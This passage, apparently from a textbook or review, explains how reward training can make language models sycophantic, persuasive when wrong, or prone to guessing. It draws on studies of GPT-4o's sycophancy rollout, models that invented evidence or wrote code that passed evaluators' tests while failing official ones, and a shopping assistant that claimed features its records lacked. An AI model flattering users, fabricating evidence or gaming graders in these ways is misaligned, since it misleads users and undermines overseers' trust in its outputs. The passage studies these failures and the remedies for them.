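This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives answers that correct the user 0.3 more reward than answers that agree, while user ratings give agreeing answers 0.5 more. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, correcting earns $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$ more overall. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, agreeing earns 0.02 more. Whether it is safe to add user ratings therefore depends on how much they disagree with the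 other signals and how heavily the developer weights them.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users.

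The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. A model just trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Only the testers' impressions were based on a different standard.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even if user trials look good. The planned changes concern testing and communication but don't include dropping user ratings from the reward.

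The episode is strong evidence that sycophancy can get worse in a widely used product without the developer noticing in time. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal.

### Sycophancy in newer models

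Many conversations with chatbots are about personal problems, where there is often no false claim to correct. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these cases by measuring how often models protect a person's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want to keep up in front of others. It compares answers from 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with answers from people.

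On 3,027 requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60% for people. Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models protected the poster's desired self-image 46 percentage points more often than human commenters did.

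It isn't clear how much of this counts as error. Advice has a looser internal standard than a summary, and comforting someone can be part of good advice. Commenters on a forum devoted to blunt verdicts may also be harsher than a good adviser.

A test that uses both sides of the same conflict is more convincing. The researchers took 1,591 posts by people who most readers thought had done nothing wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. If the first person was right, a consistent judge should side against the second. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. The models had to choose between two verdicts, though, so clearing both people could also reflect a consistent judgment that neither was at fault.

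Cheng and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour in preference data. In pairs of responses to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred responses contained validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirect answers were also slightly more common among the preferred responses. Preferred and rejected responses did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing, which the models do in most of their answers. Preferences in these datasets therefore can't easily explain why the models accept the user's framing so often, which may come from earlier stages of training.

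Preference training can also reduce at least some forms of sycophancy if someone first selects the right preferences. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one offered validation only where people had done so. Before this training, the model validated users who asked for advice 59 percentage points more often than people did. Afterwards, it validated them 12 points less often than people did. The researchers Trained another version in the same way to stop accepting the user's framing, but it accepted that framing about as often as before.

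Several of the same researchers published a related study in *Science* in 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, people whose actions a model validated became less likely to take responsibility and to apologise to others, but users often preferred the sycophantic models. If so, a developer who rewards users' immediate approval will sometimes reward advice that harms those users' relationships.

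In the most recent broad measurement, from October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for one model to 48% for another. The average across models was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The grader agreed with human judges on 92% of 299 examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Because the messages were written to provoke agreement, these rates will be higher than in ordinary use.

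The near-zero rates suggest that a modern assistant needn't be very sycophantic in this sense. But adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 points, with 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had almost no effect on average. Since the models stayed the same, a developer can't measure sycophancy once after training and assume the result will hold when the product starts storing information about its users.

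Researchers also have no agreed scale for ranking models by sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for quite different behaviours. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while another benchmark, ELEPHANT, ranks it as the least. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia clearly violates the standard of accuracy, but a warm tone or a softened criticism may not violate any standard.

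### Do models learn to make wrong answers convincing?

Sycophancy depends on what the user already believes. More worryingly, training on approval may teach a model to win over people who have no prior opinion and are trying to judge the answer carefully. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary training, without the developer intending it.

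They used two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model gets a question about a long passage, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,800 words. In the second, from the APPS dataset, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem. Both datasets have a reliable measure of correctness. For QuALITY, it is the answer chosen by several people who had no time limit. For APPS, it is a set of tests, averaging 34 per problem.

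The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on the questions, using two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, they had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

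They then hired people to evaluate the models before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments, so they had a reason to judge accuracy rather than just say which answers they liked.

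| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up in every case, while correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points can't come from easier mistakes disappearing. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

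Training made the wrong answers harder to spot. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One of them passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and it was clearly organised, with an error that was easy to find.

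### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. Most importantly, the reward models in the question-answering task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story the question was about.

No reward model can determine from this input whether an answer is correct. Let $t$ be the story, $q$ the question with its two options, and $y$ the model's answer and argument. Whether $y$ is correct depends on all three, but the reward $R(q, y)$ does not depend on $t$. If we rewrote the story so that the other option became correct, every reward would stay the same. The reward can still be higher for arguments that sound like those that usually accompany correct answers, and training would then push the policy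 to make all of its arguments sound that way.

The policy had a similar problem. The training code cut its input to fewer than 500 tokens, so the policy received only the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as insufficient. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone. The finding that correctness hardly improved was therefore almost inevitable. When the critics repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers.

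They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The same general method, with a reward model still based on human preferences, made the model much more accurate once the input included the evidence.

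The original authors disagree that these were mistakes. According to the critics, they replied that shortened texts and limited information are part of a realistic setup for human evaluation, and that human judges in earlier research also worked without the full text. This reply has some merit, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read one of the passages and the evaluators had three. But the critics say that the judges in the earlier research had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the missing text. That last complaint is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. Still, few readers would have understood from the table that the grader had no access to the evidence, and the paper presents the training as standard practice.

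The critique covers only one of the three setups and includes no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers from the repaired model would be less convincing. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs doesn't support this. When they removed the full stories again and kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell during training as it had in their copy of the original experiment. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't become more accurate, but something else, perhaps the older model or the way it was prompted, must help explain why its accuracy fell.

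The criticism applies less strongly to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs became harder to read. The critics did not retrain a model on this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if these issues accounted for most of the effect. The reward was also a weak check by design. It used only the two easiest tests, and the evaluators relied on similar tests, so a program that satisfied the reward would often satisfy the evaluators too.

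The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. In the human evaluations, people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. This shows that a model can become more misleading when its grader lacks the evidence to tell right from wrong, but not how often this happens in well-run RLHF.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs that people accepted increased much less than before. On the questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing and often left the evaluators unsure, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer and not on the quality of the argument.

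Developers can keep paid annotators better informed by giving them the source text, enough time and a way to look things up, and they can include the same source text in the reward model's input. They can't do this for users who press a thumbs-up button. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, and they limit their doubts to standard training on annotators' feedback. Users often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so at first they have little to judge a reply by except how plausible it sounds. They sometimes find out later that the reply was wrong, when the code crashes or the advice fails, but a rating given straight after the reply can't reflect that.

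## Why would a model assert what it has no grounds to believe?

A shopper who asks an online assistant whether a microwave has a quick-start button usually can't check the reply before rating it. If the shop's records don't mention the button, "yes" will probably please the shopper more than "I don't know", so rewarding the assistant for shopper satisfaction will make it say "yes" more often. Rewarding correct answers may not solve the problem, because if a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", guessing can't lower the model's score.

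### Rewarding satisfaction in a simulated shop

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech or writing produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to say the opposite, whereas a bullshitter says whatever will influence the audience, true or false. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models.

Not everyone accepts that a program can be indifferent to truth in this sense. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define its bullshit by its designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues instead treat how a model represents the facts as its belief, and the outcomes it prioritises as its intent, for practical purposes.

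Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. Each scenario has three products, and the shopper can see only the prices. The assistant also has a table of eight features for each product, with some left unspecified. The shopper asks which products have a particular feature.

The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the table showed that the cheapest product had the requested feature, in another that it lacked the feature, and in the third the feature was unspecified. They chose the cheapest product because the shopper would be most pleased to find the feature at the lowest price, and so especially disappointed by an honest "no".

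They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. A language model read each reply and judged whether the assistant had said that the product had the feature, said that it didn't, or expressed uncertainty. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| Feature of the cheapest product | Assistant says yes | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant says no |
|---|---|---|---|
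| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant usually admitted that it didn't know about an unspecified feature. Afterwards, it said that the product had the feature in 84.5% of these cases, and in 67.9% of cases where the table showed that it didn't. Overall, the share of replies that matched the table fell from 71% to 44%, while more than 80% of replies now earned the top satisfaction rating. The results for Llama-2-7b were similar.

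In one scenario, the table didn't specify whether the cheapest microwave, at $377, had a quick-start button. Before training, Llama-3-8b told the shopper that this was unclear. After training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the one for $377.

Liang and colleagues summarised the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. For a table with three rows and three columns,

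$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if claims had nothing to do with facts. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if each fact always leads to its own claim. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The trained assistant was therefore much less responsive to the facts, though not wholly indifferent to them, since it still said "yes" more often when the feature was present than when it was absent.

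### A bonus for good news

A shopper who sees only the prices can't reward a true "yes" more than a false one. Under the formula for the ideal policy, a fixed bonus for "yes" multiplies the odds of that reply by the same factor whether the feature is present, unspecified or absent. To check roughly whether such a bonus would explain the results, we can multiply Llama-3-8b's original odds by 15. This gives "yes" 99% of the time for present features, 80% for unspecified ones and 67% for absent ones. The measured rates were 98%, 85% and 68%.

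So a single bonus for good news reproduces most of the change. The calculation isn't proof, because the formula strictly applies to one prompt at a time and other rewards could produce similar averages. But it shows that a model can start making false claims on this scale without losing any information about the products. The reward only has to outweigh the model's original tendency to report what is in the table.

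Liang and colleagues also found that training raised the odds of "yes" significantly more when the feature was unspecified (about 21-fold) than when it was absent (about 16-fold). This difference is modest compared with the increase in both cases, so the missing information seems to be a smaller part of the problem than the reward.

The researchers also used evaluators' actual purchasing decisions to estimate how much each kind of misleading statement reduced the benefit evaluators got from the assistant. Paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, reduced it by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and 0.89 afterwards. The reduction from unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after), though these claims became far more frequent.

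These estimates are less reliable than the figures in the table above because they depend on a language model's labels for paltering. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label a sample of replies for paltering, the labelers barely agreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference more directly, Liang and colleagues compared what a model claims with what it appears to believe. Let $b$ be the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and let $c$ be 1 if it claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

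$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(b,c)|, \qquad r(b,c) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are "true". An index near 1 means claims have almost no linear relationship to beliefs. An index near 0 means they're closely related, as they are for both an honest model ($r$ near 1) and one that systematically says the opposite of what it believes ($r$ near −1).

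Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of statements and 0.1 to the other half. If it affirms only the likely ones, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it also affirms 60% of the unlikely ones, $\mu_1$ is 0.6, $\mu_0$ is 0.1, $\sigma_b$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.8, so $r$ and the index are both 0.5.

In the shop, the index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it. The trained models affirmed features much more often, especially those they assigned a low probability. Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

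The reasoning behind this conclusion is sensible. If training had instead taught the models to misread the table and take unspecified features as present, their measured beliefs would have become more positive along with their claims, and the two could have stayed closely related. The index rose, which suggests that the claims changed more than the beliefs did.

### How good is the evidence about belief?

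However, this measure of belief has some problems. The researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature, told it to answer 1 for "yes" or 2 for "no", and took the probability of the first token of its answer as its belief. This question had no "unknown" option, although the one they used to classify the assistant's claims had one. If the table doesn't specify a feature, neither answer is correct, and a small preference for whichever option comes first could be mistaken for a belief. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

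A multiple-choice question also differs from the conversations in which the models earned their reward. RLHF may have taught them to speak more positively to shoppers without changing how they answer a short factual question. If so, the experiment shows that the models could still retrieve the information in one setting while misreporting it in another. The information was therefore available for an honest reply, but the models need not have had a belief in mind when they were talking to the shopper.

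A more direct test would compare the forced-choice answers with the product tables before and after training. If their accuracy stayed the same, we could be more confident that training had changed only the reporting. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

The index also doesn't distinguish indifference from a bias towards one answer. The model in the worked example scored 0.5 even though it never denied a statement it rated as likely and only affirmed too many it rated as unlikely. One might reasonably call this optimism or exaggeration instead of indifference.

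The index is even harder to interpret if beliefs don't vary much. On another test, BullshitEval, the researchers calculated it only from scenarios that contained unfavourable information, such as a fund's high risks. A model that read every scenario correctly would believe nearly all of the statements about equally strongly, and its beliefs might then correlate with little else. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.952 and GPT-4o's score of 0.987 therefore may not reflect the almost complete indifference they seem to indicate. Liang and colleagues recognise that the scores are too close to the maximum to show whether different prompts change them, but the lack of variation in beliefs is a more basic problem.

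The RLHF experiment used two models that are now old, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same reward. The effect also depended heavily on the setting. In the shop, RLHF increased the four measured kinds of misleading language by 27 to 58 percentage points. The increases were only about 4 to 10 points on BullshitEval, which covers 100 kinds of assistant, and on a set of political questions.

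The paper also doesn't state whether people or a language model gave the feedback used in training. The trained models came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which proposed simulating the consequences of advice before asking for feedback on it. If the feedback came from a model, the experiment shows what happens when the grader rewards good news it can't check, but is weaker evidence of how often real shoppers would do so.

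Like training on satisfaction, a prompt can lead a model to make unsupported claims. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training.

### Why guessing pays when only accuracy counts

Suppose the shop checked answers against the actual microwave instead of using satisfaction ratings. The assistant would no longer be rewarded for saying that the microwave has a button it lacks. But if the table doesn't show whether the microwave has the button, "yes" might be right, whereas "I don't know" would never count as correct.

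Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of grading helps explain why models keep inventing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument about grading is simple. A binary grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score is

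$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever the probability $p$ of being right is greater than 0. The policy that maximizes the score is therefore to guess, even when the guess is almost certainly wrong.

Binary grading is common in practice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it some credit, but perhaps less than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favour models that guess.

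RLVR often has the same structure, since a program that compares an answer with a key may give zero to both an error and an abstention. How much this encourages guessing depends on the chance of success, $p$. Suppose a model can't tell which of its possible answers is right, so training can only change how often it attempts the question. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of an attempt by $e^{p/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 148 if $p$ is 0.5 and 2.7 if $p$ is 0.1. For a random guess at a birthday, it's only 1.03.

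So guessing always raises the expected reward, but sometimes only slightly. Questions about strangers' birthdays would, on their own, barely teach a model to guess. The habit could instead spread from easier questions, and without a KL penalty even tiny gains in reward can matter.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Models produce false statements even before reward training, once pretraining has taught them to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing generating valid statements with recognising them. Suppose we use a model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or not, where half are valid and half are random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least twice its misclassification rate, apart from two correction terms that are often small.

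Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because they follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's from frequent repetition, but it may have seen an ordinary person's only once. For such arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

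This bound applies to models whose probabilities match the training text reasonably well, and it doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer from a fixed database, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could therefore teach a model to withhold answers it's unsure about. The complaint about binary grading is that it gives developers no reason to train models this way.

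The evidence that binary grading causes the guessing is mostly indirect. Kalai and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models with different graders. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. However, this is one old model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how abstentions were graded. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which RLHF and similar methods reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions.

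### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-k$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)k,$$

which is positive when $p > k/(1+k)$. If we want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, we set $k/(1+k) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

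For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, for 0.75 it is 3, and for 0.9 it is 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model is 60% confident. Its expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer.

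The choice of penalty changes which model looks best. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30. The table shows the model's expected results at different thresholds.

| Model answers when confidence exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
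| 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 removes 36 errors but also 24 correct answers. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. A person looking for ideas may prefer a threshold of 0, which gives 62 correct answers, whereas someone checking drug doses probably wants 0.75, which leaves only 2 errors.

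Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adapt and do well at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit some users, and their ranking depends on a number that developers have to guess. They also want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for made-up facts, because a model that abstains could do well on one such test and still lose on all the others.

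The scheme requires a model to estimate its own confidence reasonably well and act on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports experiments on this with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. When its instructions gave no threshold, Gemma tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. A good test-taker would do the same if each wrong answer lost about 0.63 points. A model that had fully learned to exploit binary grading would have a threshold of 0, so Gemma was less inclined to guess than one might expect from the argument about binary grading.

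When the instructions included a threshold, Gemma gave too little weight to its confidence. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious. Stating a penalty therefore changes behaviour in roughly the right direction, but may not produce the ideal amount of guessing without further training.

### How often leading models guess

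Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they can't answer factual questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Correct answers are left out of that total, so the rate isn't the share of all answers that are wrong.

The rate varies widely between models. In fall 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort.

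The same test shows how binary grading can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the published comparison, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, was 46. This implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, so it guessed on roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

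If only correct answers count, Claude beats Gemini 68 to 59. If each wrong answer loses a point, Gemini wins 54 to 46. If each wrong answer loses three points, the same answers would give Gemini about 45 points and Claude about 2. The models might answer differently if the instructions stated the larger penalty.

The scores also suggest that a model can know a lot and still rarely guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best frontier models had net scores only slightly above 0. Carbon scored 54 on a revised version that left out the questions that had become too easy, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement.

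We can't tell from these figures which kind of training caused the differences. The models differ in their knowledge, their training, and the amount of computation they use for each answer. Google may have rewarded abstention more than OpenAI did, but Gemini's low rates could also have come from the examples it learned from before reinforcement learning. To separate these explanations, researchers have to start from the same model and change only the reward.

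### Training models to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that extended RLVR by rewarding models for saying "I don't know". The researchers varied the size of this reward across several models and datasets, including one of maths problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Training the models on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could also help them abstain when they should, if done carefully.

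Rewarding abstention is closely related to penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, $p$, is greater than $a$. An abstention reward of 0.75 sets the same threshold as an error penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining. But the differences between the rewards are a quarter as large, so with the same KL penalty, training would move the model less far from where it started.

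A high reward for abstention can also interfere with learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time but could reach 80% with practice. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model initially earns more by abstaining than by answering. As training makes attempts rarer, the model has fewer successes to learn from and may never become accurate enough for answering to earn more. This could partly explain why larger models lose less performance, since they would start above that level of accuracy on more problems. A developer could reduce the risk by training for accuracy first and adding the abstention reward later.

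Alternatively, a developer can ask the model to answer and state its confidence, $s$. The Brier penalty, a standard way to score stated confidence, is $(1-s)^2$ for a correct answer and $s^2$ for a wrong one. If the true probability of being correct is $p$, the average penalty is lowest at $s = p$. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% confidence and 0.40 when it claims to be certain.

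The penalty alone wouldn't be a good reward, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer solves this. If the model's stated confidence matches the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and accurately stating that probability. Unlike an abstention threshold, this reward encourages the model to attempt difficult questions.

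Both methods can conflict with users' approval. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones, and reward models can inherit this preference. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered people's ratings more than factual errors did. Suppose an accuracy grader gives 0.5 for abstaining, but a second grader, trained on users' ratings, gives any confident answer 0.4 more than "I don't know". If the developer adds the two rewards, answering has the higher expected reward whenever $p + 0.4 > 0.5$, so the threshold for answering drops from 50% confidence to 10%.

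## What happens to summaries when training rewards preference, support or usefulness?

A model that summarises an article has all the information it needs in the article, unlike a shopping assistant, which may have to guess because its records are incomplete. A grader with the same article can check the summary, though this takes time. Developers have rewarded summaries that people prefer, that an automatic checker accepts as supported, or that let a later reader carry on as if it had the full text.

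### Support, coverage and emphasis

A faithful summary contains only what the source supports, includes what matters most, and gives each point roughly the weight it has in the source. Suppose the article about the bridge has nine paragraphs on the closure and one on a councillor who objects to the noise. A summary that covers only the councillor has no false claims but leaves out the closure. A summary with one sentence on the closure and two on the councillor has no false claims either, but it makes the closure seem more controversial than the article does.

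Researchers can ask people to judge a summary's accuracy and coverage separately. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people rate each on a seven-point scale. A summary with even one small unsupported statement could score at most 5 for accuracy. A summary that left out one important piece of information scored about 4 for coverage. These ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and raters miss errors.

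The usual automatic measure of support is an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text implies another. These classifiers tend to favour sentences that reuse the source's wording. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, sorted machine-written sentences by their similarity to the closest sentence in the source. Their checker accepted 75% of the least similar third and 91% of the most similar third. Part of this difference may reflect real errors, since a model has more chances to make a mistake when it rewords the source.

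A program can measure coverage by counting how many facts from the source appear in the summary, but trivial facts count as much as important ones unless someone decides in advance which facts matter. Emphasis is even harder to check because it depends on the proportions of the whole summary, which can't be judged one sentence at a time. The instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters come closest to addressing emphasis, because they reserved the top accuracy score for summaries with no "misleading implications".

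### Training on preferences

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of RLHF. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. The model received both the post and the summary, unlike the reward models of Wen and colleagues, which never received the story.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. RLHF raised a 6.7-billion-parameter model's ratings for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, with the largest improvement in coverage. Its summaries also became longer, which explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained version.

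The researchers prepared these labelers unusually well, training them, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checking their work. Even so, the instructions for comparing summaries listed accuracy third among six qualities in rough order of importance, after essence and clarity. In one randomly chosen comparison, a dog owner wrote that only the drug Comfortis had worked against fleas. One summary stated that the fleas were becoming resistant to Comfortis, and the other stated that nothing had worked. Both are wrong, so a labeler who has to pick one trains the reward model to prefer one error to the other.

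The researchers also tested the effects of excessive optimisation by training several policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. People then compared the results with the authors' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less while the reward model predicted that people would like them more, until its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This shows that the reward $R$ can diverge from the human rating $H$. Because the experiment measured preference and not faithfulness, we don't know how many of the disliked summaries contained unsupported claims.

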